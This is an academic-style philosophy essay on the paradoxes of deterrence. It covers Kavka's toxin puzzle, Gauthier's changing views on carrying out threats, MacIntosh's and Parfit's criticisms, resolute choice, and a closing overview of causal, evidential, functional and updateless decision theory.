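In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. It cannot safely bluff, because leaks or spies would probably expose the bluff. Yet if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, and the nation accepts that these are conclusive reasons not to retaliate.

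Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offence takes place. A bluff would probably fail.
2. The intention would very likely prevent the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do great harm, and the retaliation would do roughly as much as the offence, or less.
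4. If the offence took place anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka admits that such situations are rare, because a bluff usually has a good chance of working. A bluff is most likely to fail if the defender is a poor liar or a group that has to decide collectively, or if the opponent is shrewd and knows the defender well.

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka revised the condition about the size of the harms. The new version requires that everyone's gains and losses, weighted by their probabilities, strongly favour having the intention. An intention that is almost certain to deter the offence can then qualify even if the retaliation would do more harm than the offence.

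### Kavka's three paradoxes

Kavka draws three conclusions about these situations:

1. It can be right to form the intention to do something that one knows it would be wrong to do.
2. A rational and morally good agent cannot form that intention, although a worse agent can.
3. It can be right for a rational and good agent to try to corrupt itself.

The claim that it can be right to intend a wrong contradicts a principle most people take for granted. If a man's murder plot fails only because his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think he is as bad as a murderer. Kavka argues that an intention normally matters only because of the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also has what he calls autonomous effects, since it changes what other people do even if nobody acts on it. If it works, the occasion for retaliating never arises. An agent can therefore want to have the intention without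 wanting to retaliate.

This argument depends on Kavka's moral assumption that, when enormous harm and serious injustice are at stake, an agent should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided that this involves at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Someone who thinks it is always wrong even to intend evil will reject the assumption and avoid the paradox.

Kavka argues that a rational, morally good agent can't form the intention to retaliate. If the agent doesn't treat conclusive moral reasons as conclusive, it isn't morally good. If it does, but is disposed to retaliate anyway, it isn't rational. The agent could vow to retaliate, but Kavka counts this only as trying to form the intention. A vengeful agent, who wants to punish the offender whatever happens to everyone else, can form it.

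A good agent therefore has a reason to become more vengeful. It can't do this just by deciding to, so it has to undergo something that will change its values, such as a programme of re-education. Kavka compares it to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Kavka's agent hands the decision to a future version of itself, much as Schelling's threatener could hand it to a vengeful delegate or a machine.

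A good person would probably fail to corrupt himself, so bluffing might seem more sensible. Kavka replies that he could do both, and that even a small chance of corrupting himself makes the attempt worthwhile if the offence to be deterred is terrible enough. He adds that a government that already intends to carry out its threat might do wrong by reforming itself.

### Moral and instrumental versions

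In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, David Lewis (1984) points out that there are two paradoxes here. One is about instrumental rationality, or how well an act serves the agent's ends, whatever they are. The other is about whether the act is morally good or evil. They coincide only if the agent's ends are both good and urgent enough that it would be wrong to pursue them badly.

Kavka later gave an example of the moral paradox without the instrumental one. Suppose A can deter B only by sincerely threatening B's whole group. A longs to see offenders suffer and is indifferent to the rest of the group. If B commits the offence, retaliating would be wrong because it would kill innocent people, but it would serve A's ends. An extortionist in the threat game faces only the instrumental paradox. He has no moral case for forming the intention to punish, but forming it would serve his ends and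 acting on it would not.

A theory of expected utility maximisation has to deal with the instrumental version. Kavka presents it as three claims that can't all be true:

- Once the offence has taken place, it would be irrational to retaliate.
- Beforehand, it is rational to form the intention to retaliate.
- If an act would be irrational in certain circumstances, it is irrational to form the intention to do it in those circumstances.

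Kavka and Lewis give up the principle linking the rationality of an intention to that of the act. Gauthier, in the view he held until the 1990s, kept that principle and concluded that retaliating would be rational. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) agrees with Gauthier that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

Others keep the principle in its moral form and conclude that forming the intention is wrong. Kavka discusses an example by James Sterba, in which a gunman sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. He will probably never have to fire, but his intention is still wrong. Kavka replies with a variant in which you stole the money from the gunman, and taking it back at gunpoint is his only way to pay for an emergency operation that will save his child's life. It is then much less clear that he is wrong to form the intention, although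 the act he intends is just as violent. The original example may therefore seem convincing mainly because the gunman is a robber.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Kavka described a case with no opponent, war or moral question. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. He will pay you $1 million by 10 a.m. tomorrow if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will reliably detect whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind after receiving it.

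Getting rich this way is harder than it looks. You can't plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink the toxin. The contract also rules out the usual commitment devices, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, signing away your fortune to your least favourite political party, or having a hypnotist implant the intention.

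Suppose the million is worth 100 to you and a day of illness is worth −1. If you formed the intention and then drank, you would end up with 99, which is far better than 0. By the afternoon, though, the money is either in the bank or it isn't. Drinking makes you worse off by 1 in both cases, so an act-by-act maximiser won't drink. It can foresee this at midnight, so it can't sincerely intend to drink.

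In the threat game, a refusal might make the threatener angry enough to punish, or the threatener might be able to form the intention because it will probably never have to act on it. Neither explanation works for the toxin case, because nobody has provoked you and the afternoon is certain to come. The only obstacle to forming the intention is that your reason for having it is not a reason for drinking.

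Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, and that people can no more choose them for a reward than they can choose their beliefs. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention to drink, but they disagree about why. A 2024 talk, *The Toxin Puzzle and Its Implications for a Theory of Intention*, reviewed several explanations, including that the person has no reason to drink and that she doesn't believe she will. It proposed that people can't intend to do what they believe they won't try to do. These explanations may give different answers for someone who is unsure what she will do, but they all imply that a maximiser can't form the intention if it is certain it won't drink.

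Kavka also used the puzzle against Gauthier's earlier view. Suppose you somehow formed the intention and have received the money. Kavka thinks it would surely be irrational to drink the toxin now, so a rational intention can lead to an irrational act. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy likewise rejects two arguments that drinking is rational if the intention was, one of which appeals to a promise to oneself.

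Kavka called his argument conclusive, but it won't persuade anyone willing to say that you should drink the toxin. Another of his arguments relies less on the reader's intuition about that case. If a billionaire gave a fortune to everyone who had some mildly irrational trait, it might be rational to try to acquire the trait, but the money wouldn't make the trait itself rational, or the acts it leads to. If so, Gauthier can't show that carrying out threats is rational just by showing that people disposed to carry them out end up better off.

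### Lewis's two verdicts

Lewis thinks it is consistent to approve of the intention and condemn the retaliation, because they are two acts performed at different times. In the threat game, the threatener should form the intention to punish but should back down if the target refuses. Lewis finds it sad that forming this intention might cause the threatener to punish when it shouldn't.

Lewis extends this answer to the people who operate nuclear weapons. If they have sincerely resolved to commit a pointless massacre in order to protect their country, they are both benefactors and fiends. He sees no need to combine these into one overall judgement and leaves that to anyone who believes in a last judgement.

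In a footnote, Lewis raises a difficulty for the instrumental version. Muttering "I shall" in the right tone of voice doesn't create an intention. An intention seems to be some combination of beliefs and desires about your own future acts, so to implant one in yourself you would have to implant something that would motivate you to act on it. That would be a desire, and once you had it, acting on it would be instrumentally rational, so the paradox would disappear.

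He replies that the new desire may not fit with the agent's other desires. Retaliating would then be rational only in the minimal sense that it would satisfy one of the agent's desires, without serving its desires as a whole.

This reply is hard to express in terms of expected utility. As with the angry farmer, if the new desire is part of the threatener's utility function, the threatener is maximising when it punishes. If the desire merely drives its behaviour, it has stopped maximising. Either way, no maximiser knowingly chooses an act that is worse by its current utilities. Lewis's minimal sense of rationality seems to describe a person whose desires, as is often the case, haven't settled into a single ranking.

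### Whether nuclear deterrence is a real case

Lewis thinks the paradox is good fun for philosophers but has nothing to do with the way the United States actually deterred the Soviet Union. The paradox requires a commander who knows that retaliation would achieve nothing but vengeance, and he thinks no commander could know this. After a large attack, the president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were. He wouldn't know how much of the country would survive or what the enemy would do next. A counterattack might destroy weapons the enemy hadn't fired yet or stop the war, but it might also be useless or provoke a further attack.

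Suppose that in the threat game, punishing a refusal has some chance of making the target comply after all, which would bring in the usual 10. Punishing has a positive expected utility if that chance is above one half. The threatener could then intend to punish without paradox, because punishing would be its best act.

Lewis believes that American commanders intended to retaliate only if it would be right, and that this was frightening enough to deter the enemy. Even a strike aimed only at unfired missiles would do enormous damage, and the enemy couldn't be sure that the Americans would stop there. If the commanders did intend a useless massacre, Lewis says there would still be no paradox, because they were wrong to form that intention when it wasn't needed for deterrence.

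Kavka replies that nobody knows whether the milder intention is enough. It may deter cautious leaders, but deterrence also has to work against reckless ones who may come to power later. Other governments might be as slow to recognise such leaders as the Western democracies were with Hitler. An enemy that knew its opponent would strike only targets far from cities could also move its most valuable forces into cities.

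He is equally doubtful about a policy of leaving the decision open until an attack comes. He thinks a nation can intend to retaliate even if its leaders haven't made up their minds, as long as it has the weapons and the plans to do so and probably would.

Lewis has the stronger argument on one point, because his opponents' case depends on a commander who is confident that retaliation would be useless, and a commander can seldom be that sure during a war. His claim that the milder threat deters just as well is harder to support. He points out that a far smaller arsenal deterred Stalin, but one success can't show how a different leader would behave.

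### Kroon on anger

Kavka thinks an agent has to become less than fully rational, or less good, before it can intend to retaliate. Kroon (1996) disagrees in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, although he accepts that the retaliation itself would be irrational.

Kroon first argues that a rational person can arrange to behave irrationally later. His example is Smith, a woman with a brain condition that would make her psychotic if a certain group attacked her, with disastrous results for the attackers. Doctors could cure her, but she declines because the condition keeps her safe. Her choice seems sensible. But Smith doesn't intend her psychotic behaviour, so Kroon needs something more to explain a deterrent intention.

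In Kroon's explanation, the defender imagines the attack happening despite everything she has done to prevent it, and the thought makes her angry. While she is imagining this, she wants revenge more than she wants to protect her own interests, and she decides that she would retaliate. Kroon calls this an imaginative preconstruction of the choice. She still accepts that retaliating would be stupid, and if she stayed fully rational after a real attack, she wouldn't do it. But she and her enemy both know that even a rational person might not stay rational in such circumstances. She therefore acquires the weapons and avoids long reviews or delays that would get in the way of using them.

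In the threat game, suppose both sides expect anger to make the threatener punish 30% of refusals. This exceeds the target's 20% threshold, so a target that understands the situation complies. If 90% of targets comply, the threat is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 5 = 8.85. Kroon compares this with Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, but the defender has deliberately cultivated the anger her threat depends on.

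Kroon admits that people often overestimate how fiercely they would react, as with the bravado audiences feel during violent films. He thinks this is a serious problem for threats made on behalf of others, such as the American promise to retaliate for an attack on Western Europe. It matters less when the attack would destroy what the defender cares about most. If deterrence fails and she retaliates, Kroon says she has been unlucky, because an equally clear-headed defender whose enemy never attacked would have remained fully rational.

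It is not clear that Kroon's defender intends to retaliate, because she expects that she might do it only if her reason fails. Kroon's fallback position is that her vengeful state of mind is enough for a serious threat, even if philosophers refuse to call it a rational intention. That is probably all he needs to predict what the two sides will do.

Kroon later acknowledged that his account could seem to describe an intention to become irrational. In *Just Imagine* (2004), he turned to smaller threats, such as a woman's threat to leave her partner if he goes on cheating. Before she makes the threat, leaving would be against her interests. If he ignores it, she has her dignity to defend, because staying would mean accepting a humiliation. Kroon thinks that leaving could then be rational but not required, because she might reasonably care more about security than about dignity.

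Kroon treats the toxin in the same way. A person can imagine having resolved to drink it and see that backing out would show a lack of integrity. If she cares enough about her integrity, she can rationally form the intention and drink the toxin. In terms of utility, the agent must value her dignity or integrity more than what she loses by acting, and her own threat or resolution makes that preference relevant. Kavka had excluded such people from his puzzle by stipulating that you take no pride in always keeping promises to yourself. Kroon has shown how some people might win the million, but Kavka can still say that a person without this pride could not.

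### What a maximiser would do after a refusal

On Kavka's and Lewis's view, a maximiser facing a target that can see through bluffs would, if it could, turn itself into an agent that carries out threats. If the target then refused and the agent punished it, the agent would be acting irrationally by its original standards. Whether it would punish depends on how it had changed itself beforehand.

| What the threatener did | After a refusal | Whether it is maximising |
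|---|---|---|
| Vowed to punish, and changed nothing else | It backs down | Yes, but it never really intended to punish |
| Gave itself a desire to punish worth 8 | It punishes | Yes by its new utilities, no by its old ones |
| Damaged its ability to compare −5 with 0 | It punishes unless it recovers first | No |
| Cultivated its anger | It punishes if the anger is strong enough | Only if the anger has changed its utilities |

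The difference between a new desire and damaged reasoning matters most when the threatener has time to reconsider. An agent that now wants to punish will see no mistake in its plan, however long it thinks, but an agent with damaged reasoning may recover. Kavka says that a failed deterrer who regained full rationality would not retaliate. A target that expects such a recovery has less reason to comply, so a threatener that chooses how to change itself should prefer a change that will still be in place after the target refuses.

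A lasting change may harm the threatener in other ways. Someone who has learned to enjoy revenge may take it even when there is nobody to deter, and the threatener has to subtract those expected losses from the value of the threat.

People can rarely remake their desires for a single threat. Lewis thinks that deliberate self-corruption is artificial, and that a person who needs to be vengeful is more likely to stop trying to improve himself. His behaviour is then easier to predict, because a man who has kept his bad temper has probably shown it before. But if a threatener has deliberately acquired a new desire, a target that knows only the threatener's past behaviour may wrongly expect it to back down, and so defy the threat.

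## Judging the act by the plan it belongs to

Some philosophers think punishing a refusal can be rational, in which case a threatener wouldn't need to corrupt itself. They use expected utility to choose between plans, and they count an act as rational if it belongs to a plan that was rational to adopt, even when another act would now be better. An agent that chooses this way is a plan maximiser. If it expects nine targets in ten to comply with a sincere threat, it makes the threat because the plan is worth 8.5. If the target refuses, it punishes and loses 5.

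Gauthier gave the best-known defence of this view in his 1984 article *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*. Ten years later he rejected its main conclusion.

### Gauthier's 1984 argument

Davion (1995), in *Souci et connexion dans l’éthique de la politique générale*, describes a nation in much the same position as Kavka's. This nation wants as few nuclear strikes as possible, so the outcome it likes least is one in which it has to launch a strike of its own.

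Suppose that no attack is worth 1 to the nation, an attack followed by retaliation is worth 0, and an attack without retaliation is worth u, somewhere in between. Let a be the chance of an attack if the nation would hold back, and b the chance if it would retaliate. The two policies then have these expected utilities:

Holding back: (1 − a) + au = 1 − a(1 − u)

Retaliating: (1 − b) + 0 = 1 − b

Retaliating is the better policy if b is less than a(1 − u), which is the same as

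(a − b)/a > u

So the policy has to cut the probability of attack by a proportion greater than u. Suppose u is 0.4. If the policy cuts the probability from 50% to 10%, the proportional reduction is 0.8, and the policy is worth 0.9 against 0.7 for holding back. If it cuts the probability only to 40%, the reduction is 0.2, and the policy is worth 0.6, so holding back is better. The starting probability doesn't affect which option is better, so the policy is also better if it cuts the probability from five in a thousand to one in a thousand, which is again a reduction of 0.8.

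The threat game fits the same formula. On a scale where compliance is worth 1 to the threatener and carrying out the threat is worth 0, dropping the matter is worth 5/15, or 1/3. Without a sincere threat the target always refuses, so to break even the threat must lower the chance of refusal from 1 to 2/3, which matches the earlier threshold of a 1/3 chance of compliance.

Gauthier's opponents can accept all of this, because it shows only which policy is best to adopt. His controversial next step is to claim that if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is rational to act on it. In a passage that Davion quotes, he argues that the nation's leaders already counted the harm of retaliating, weighted by its probability, when they formed the intention, so they shouldn't count it again once deterrence has failed. On his view, the nation retaliates because its policy had a high expected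 utility only if it was willing to do so. It isn't trying to set an example or improve its prospects.

This step assumes that an act inherits its rationality from the intention or disposition that produces it. MacIntosh (1991) calls this the inheritance principle in *Retaliation Rationalized*. One argument for the principle is that nobody can rationally intend an act she considers irrational, so if it is rational to intend to retaliate, retaliating must be rational too. As MacIntosh says, this sounds like a non sequitur, since retaliating isn't rational just because it would suit the nation if it were.

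Gauthier also appealed to the unity of an agent's life. According to Davion, he thought a fully rational agent assesses large stretches of her activity together and doesn't judge each act from the present moment. Kroon finds a related idea in the article: it is odd to call someone irrational for carrying out a rational intention when nothing inside her has changed. But Kroon thinks this appeal to integrity can be turned against Gauthier. If the agent would reject such useless destruction in every other context, it is hard to see how she could intend it here and keep her integrity.

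### Whether act-by-act maximising defeats itself

Gauthier's deeper complaint is that act-by-act maximisers do badly by their own standards. He illustrates this with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together than alone. But she is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so once her neighbour has helped her, she would gain nothing by helping him. He is a good judge of sincerity and knows this, so he doesn't help her. She wants her life to go as well as possible, but it goes worse because she always chooses the act that will make it go best from then on.

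Someone might reply that she has done as well as a rational person could, and that people with other characters are simply luckier. Gauthier answers that being rational doesn't limit what she can do, as having weak arms would. She could help the neighbour, and her reasons are supposed to guide her choice among the things she could do.

A better reply is that she should make herself irrational in a useful way, perhaps by convincing herself that returning help is always rational. Gauthier admits that this position is consistent. But he thinks we should prefer an account on which rational deliberation doesn't defeat its own aim, if one is available. He proposes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting the acts it makes possible as well as those it selects. The benefits include being able to give a sincere assurance.

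Gauthier also compares making a resolution with using a commitment device. In the toxin puzzle, it would be worth spending a miserable night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning, if that was the only way to get the million. Resolving to drink would get the same money without that night, so he thinks it must be rational too. By the same reasoning, a threatener that would give up 3 to install a device, leaving it with 5.5, should prefer to resolve to punish and keep 8.5.

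Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, criticises a similar argument about the morality of punishment. Larry Alexander and Warren Quinn had each argued that if someone may set up a machine to carry out a threat, he may also carry it out by hand. Finkelstein objects that a person with a machine chooses only once, at the start, when the threat may still deter. A person without one has to choose again after the threat has failed, and Alexander and Quinn assume that this second choice makes no difference. Gauthier's comparison has the same weakness.

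Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejects the complaint about self-defeat. An ordinary maximiser also has reason to become trustworthy, or to become someone who fulfils threats, whenever that disposition would be best. Parfit disagrees with Gauthier only about whether the resulting acts are rational. Like Kavka, who imagines a billionaire rewarding an irrational trait, Parfit thinks that irrationality could sometimes be beneficial on any theory. If a demon rewarded people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false.

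I find Parfit's argument convincing as far as it goes, but Gauthier can still say that rationality isn't worth much if the people who have it would give something up to be rid of it.

### Whether the plan still counts after a refusal

Even someone who accepts the inheritance principle can deny that the nation should retaliate. Vorobej gave the argument in *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986), and MacIntosh reports and develops it. The nation's best disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but after an attack there is nothing left to deter, so its best disposition is then to hold back. If acts inherit their rationality from the best disposition, holding back is then the rational act. The nation can foresee this, so it can't rationally intend to retaliate even before an attack.

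In the threat game, a threatener that chose the best disposition afresh after a refusal would back down, exactly as an act-by-act maximiser would.

Gauthier answers that the threatener has already allowed for failure, so recalculating after the threat fails counts the loss twice. MacIntosh replies that the situation has changed. Earlier, success and failure were both possible, but now success is impossible and the loss is certain unless the agent changes its mind. Gauthier could add that a disposition is useless as a deterrent if the agent will drop it when the threat fails. But this shows only that the agent would benefit if keeping the disposition were rational.

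The agent might make its disposition to retaliate irrevocable, like a doomsday machine inside its head. Adopting the disposition could then be rational, but the agent would no longer choose to retaliate after an attack. Gauthier wanted to show that a free and rational agent could make that choice, but this version of his theory replaces it with a commitment device.

Davion accepts that it often makes sense to judge policies instead of single acts. Her example, from John Rawls, is punishing an innocent person to deter crime. Doing it once might have good results, but a policy of doing it would destroy trust in the courts. But the reason for judging policies is to get better results, and that gives nobody a reason to continue a policy that has failed. She proposes a reconsideration principle, under which a policy is justified by its consequences at any given time only if it is likely to do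 some good then or later. Retaliation does not meet this condition once deterrence has failed.

Parfit tests the inheritance principle with a story about two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One has become a threat-fulfiller, and keeps trying to make the other his slave by threatening to set off a bomb. She protects herself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which should leave him with no reason to make them. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for her to refuse, even though she knows he will kill them both.

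Gauthier at first accepted this. He later held that she needn't stick to a disposition once she knows that acquiring it has made her life go worse. Parfit then supposes that the disposition once saved her life, so acquiring it was good for her overall, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier's revised view still implies that she should die over a coconut, and Parfit asks why a past benefit should give her any reason to do that.

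Parfit's other case comes from Schelling. A robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, seeing that threats are useless, gives up. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such behaviour is useful, since it convinces the robber that the man is mad. But if the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. Taking the drug was rational, and the burning is a regrettable side effect. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, and thinks that acting on a useful disposition can be irrational in the same way.

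### Gauthier's 1994 reversal

By 1994, Gauthier had a new test. An agent who has given an assurance or made a threat should ask whether going through with it will leave her better off than if she had never committed herself. If so, she should go through with it, even if breaking her word would be better still. If not, the commitment was foolish, and she should do whatever is best now.

Suppose someone offers $100 for something worth more than that to her, and then learns that the seller would have taken $50. She should still pay the $100, because she is better off than if she had made no offer. But if she promises to meet a friend whatever happens, forgetting that she has to prepare for an important interview, she can break the promise.

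The test distinguishes the harvest case from the case in which two farmers maintain a lane together. The farmer nearer the road threatens to let the lane fall into ruin if her neighbour stops contributing, but he stops anyway.

| | Assurance about the harvest | Threat about the lane |
|---|---|---|
| She never commits herself | She harvests alone | She maintains the lane alone |
| She goes through with it | They both get help | The lane falls into ruin |
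| She goes back on it | She gets help and gives none | She maintains the lane alone |

Returning the neighbour's help is worse for her than cheating him, but better than harvesting alone, so she should return it. Letting the lane fall into ruin is worse for her than maintaining it alone, which she would have done if she had never made the threat, so she should back down. In the threat game, the threatener gets −5 by carrying out the threat and would have had 0 if it had never made the threat, so it should back down too.

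When it stands alone, almost every threat that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out fails in this way, except when the threatener misjudged the losses. Gauthier still thinks that rational agents can't intend to do what they know they will have no reason to do, so on his view they can't sincerely make such a threat either.

On Gauthier's earlier view, the farmer should look back at her original calculation, confirm that the threat was a good bet, and carry it out. He now argues that a refusal teaches her that making the threat was not to her advantage, however reasonable the bet was, and that she would be ignoring this if she carried it out. A farmer whose neighbour has helped with the harvest learns no such thing, because giving her assurance had the result she hoped for.

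The new test also rules out some useful assurances. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the person who gives the assurance and a 20% chance of being worth nothing. Doing without help is worth 5. The exchange has an expected value of 6.4, so she would like to promise to return the help whatever happens. But if she is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave her with 0, when doing without help would have given her 5, so the test doesn't require her to keep it. Her neighbour gets 10 if she returns his help, 0 if she doesn't, and 9 if he never helps. He can foresee that she will return it only 80% of the time. Helping is therefore worth 8 to him, less than the 9 he gets by not helping, so he doesn't help.

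#### Policies of threatening

Gauthier makes an exception for threats that belong to a general policy. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. In a particular case, retaliating may leave the firm worse off, even counting the effect on its reputation. But if the firm does better overall with the policy than without it, Gauthier thinks it should retaliate.

Suppose a threatener plays the threat game ten times. Seven targets comply, and it punishes the other three. It ends up with 70 − 15 = 55, compared with 0 if it had never adopted the policy, so each punishment passes the test. Four compliances would still leave it ahead, with 40 − 30 = 10, but three would leave it with 30 − 35 = −5, and the policy would have proved foolish. Gauthier also counts benefits that the agent still expects, so a threatener whose first target refuses may punish if it has good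 reason to expect enough compliance later.

A policy can't include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would be disastrous for the threatener to carry out. Suppose the threatener adds a threat that gains 10 if it works and loses 1,000 if the threatener has to carry it out, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusal. Its expected value is 9.99 − 1 = 8.99, slightly more than that of the ordinary threat. But if the target refuses, carrying it out would turn the 55 from the other threats into −945. The threatener would then be far worse off than if it had never had a policy of threatening, so it should back down. Because the threatener knows this in advance, it can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier, who defended nuclear deterrence in 1984, accepts that rational deterrence is more limited than he had thought.

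Parfit's question about the coconut is awkward for this part of the theory. If the last of the ten targets refuses, the threatener already has its 70 and keeps it whether or not it punishes. It ends up with 55 if it punishes and 60 if it backs down. Gauthier can say that it would never have collected the 70 without being ready to punish, but he made the same argument in 1984 and gave it up for single threats because of what a refusal reveals. It isn't clear why a refusal should count against a single threat but not against one in a group of ten.

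Finkelstein rejects the moral counterpart of this solution. Police who shoot a fleeing suspect after warning him might defend the shooting by pointing to the other suspects whom the practice persuades to stop. She thinks this defence would use him as an example to others, when he is owed a justification that applies to his own case. She argues instead that Gauthier was wrong to separate threats from assurances, and that his account of assurances can also cover deterrent threats.

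### MacIntosh's criticism and his alternative

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that both of Gauthier's theories end up recommending the same acts as ordinary maximising. Vorobej's argument applies to assurances too. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer's best intention is to cheat him. The neighbour can foresee that she will revert to this intention, so he doesn't help. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. He thinks it arises because Gauthier leaves the agent's desires unchanged, so the most useful intention changes as soon as the other side has acted.

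MacIntosh also doubts that the 1994 theory makes the agent's life go better than the 1984 one. The 1994 theory protects a nation from the unlikely disaster of having to retaliate, but exposes it to attacks that a threat would probably have prevented. An agent who keeps an assurance is at least better off than if she had never given it, while an agent who carries out a threat has no such consolation. But both give up something they could still have, and MacIntosh sees no obvious reason why a rational agent could do that to keep an assurance but not to carry out a threat.

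His most ambitious charge is that the 1994 theory is incoherent. Suppose a leader could have herself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. This would make her life go better, so she ought to do it. But it would also give her an intention that is irrational under the theory, so she ought not to. Parfit's drug case suggests an answer. The man should take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is still irrational. It may be uncomfortable for a theory to imply that someone should bring about an irrational state, but that doesn't make its advice about whether to take the drug contradictory.

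MacIntosh agrees with the early Gauthier that carrying out a threat can be rational, and has argued since 1991 that the agent's preferences should change. The nation starts out wanting as little harm as possible. The best way to achieve this is to come to want as little harm as possible unless someone attacks, and retaliation above all if someone does. If an attack comes, retaliating is then ordinary maximising. The nation has no reason to revert to its old desire, because it would judge that change by its new ones. Kavka and Lewis had worried that a desire to retaliate might conflict with the agent's other desires. MacIntosh answers that the agent should revise its whole preference ranking.

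In the threat game, this means that the threatener gives itself a desire to punish worth more than 5. MacIntosh thinks such a change is rationally required as well as useful. He also thinks a fully rational agent's desires would change automatically, without hypnosis or drugs, much as beliefs change in response to evidence.

MacIntosh gives an example in which you can satisfy a desire by giving it up. Someone will give you a thing you badly want, but only if you come to badly want not to have it. You can get it this way, though you won't enjoy it. He points out that people often want things they will never enjoy, such as for their families to inherit their money.

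The comparison with belief is less persuasive. Evidence for a belief makes it more likely to be true, but the usefulness of wanting revenge doesn't make revenge more worth having. MacIntosh can reply that, on the Humean view he shares with Gauthier, an outcome is worth having only because somebody wants it. Even so, few people's desires change as soon as a change would be useful. For everyone else, his theory recommends the same self-modification as before, which is just as hard to carry out.

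### Resolute choice and separability

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended sticking to a plan without first changing what one wants. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he contrasted two ways of handling a plan that one will later be tempted to abandon. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and considers only plans that she would follow. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and follows it because she has adopted it, even if she would choose differently coming to the decision fresh.

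In the threat game, a sophisticated threatener knows it would back down, so it makes no sincere threat unless it can install a commitment device. A resolute threatener makes the threat and punishes the target if it refuses. If targets can recognise its resolve, it gets the 8.5 without giving up anything for a device. McClennen saw this kind of advantage as an argument for resolute choice, since the resolute chooser satisfies the same preferences better.

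Resolute choice conflicts with separability, the premise that at any point in a decision an agent should choose as she would if the remaining part were the whole problem, ignoring branches that can no longer occur. Suppose two agents have the same preferences, and each can lose 5 to make someone else lose 50. One has just had a threat refused, while the other has made no threat and has come across the opportunity by chance. Separability implies that they should choose alike, so if the second should walk away, the first should too. A resolute threatener would punish in the first situation but walk away in the second.

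In most decisions, an expected utility maximiser loses nothing by accepting separability. Someone who plans in the morning to take an umbrella if it rains will still want to take it when the rain starts, because her plan does not affect the weather. A threatener's plan does affect the target's choice, if the target can tell what the plan is. The plan to punish is valuable because it makes refusal less likely, but the threatener gets this benefit only if the target complies, so it is no longer available after a refusal.

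Defenders of separability argue that the agent should therefore leave it out. Nothing the agent does now can bring back the 10 it hoped for, and all the consequences of punishing fall in the branch it has reached. If it cares about being true to its plan, the two agents in the example don't have the same preferences, and separability allows them to choose differently. If it doesn't care, it gives up 5 by punishing and gets nothing it wants. The defenders can agree that resolute agents do better on average when others recognise their resolve. They take this, as Parfit would, as a reason to become resolute rather than a reason to punish.

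McClennen's supporters can answer that separability is itself a claim about what is rational, and that agents who accept it do worse by their own preferences or have to spend resources on commitment devices that resolute agents don't need. But a threatener whose threat has just failed gained nothing from being resolute on this occasion, and for a single encounter the defence of separability seems the stronger argument. That defence is weaker if the target chose by accurately predicting what the threatener would do, which is the kind of case that functional and updateless decision theory address.

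## Threats between agents who can predict each other

A threatener decides whether to punish only after the target has refused, so punishing cannot change the refusal. But the target may have refused because it predicted what the threatener would do. Some decision theorists think that an agent in this position should choose as if its decision also determined the prediction. If they are right, an expected utility maximiser can carry out a threat even when punishing harms it too, without changing its preferences or committing itself beforehand.

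### Four ways to count consequences

The formula for expected utility uses the probability of each outcome if the agent performs the act. It doesn't define that "if", so decision theorists can agree on the formula and still disagree about what to do. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) presents causal, evidential and functional decision theory as competing ways to calculate expected utility. Updateless decision theory, a fourth theory, changes the point from which the agent calculates it.

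- An agent following causal decision theory counts only what its act would bring about. It treats everything else as fixed, including predictions that others have already made.
- An agent following evidential decision theory considers how well things are likely to go, given that it performs the act. It counts whatever the act is evidence for, even if the act does nothing to cause it.
- An agent following functional decision theory thinks of its choice as the output of a procedure, and picks the output that would lead to the best result. If somebody has predicted the agent by working through the same procedure, the agent supposes that a different output would have meant a different prediction.
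- An agent following updateless decision theory picks the policy that would have looked best before it learned what situation it was in. It then acts on that policy, even if its observations make another act look better.

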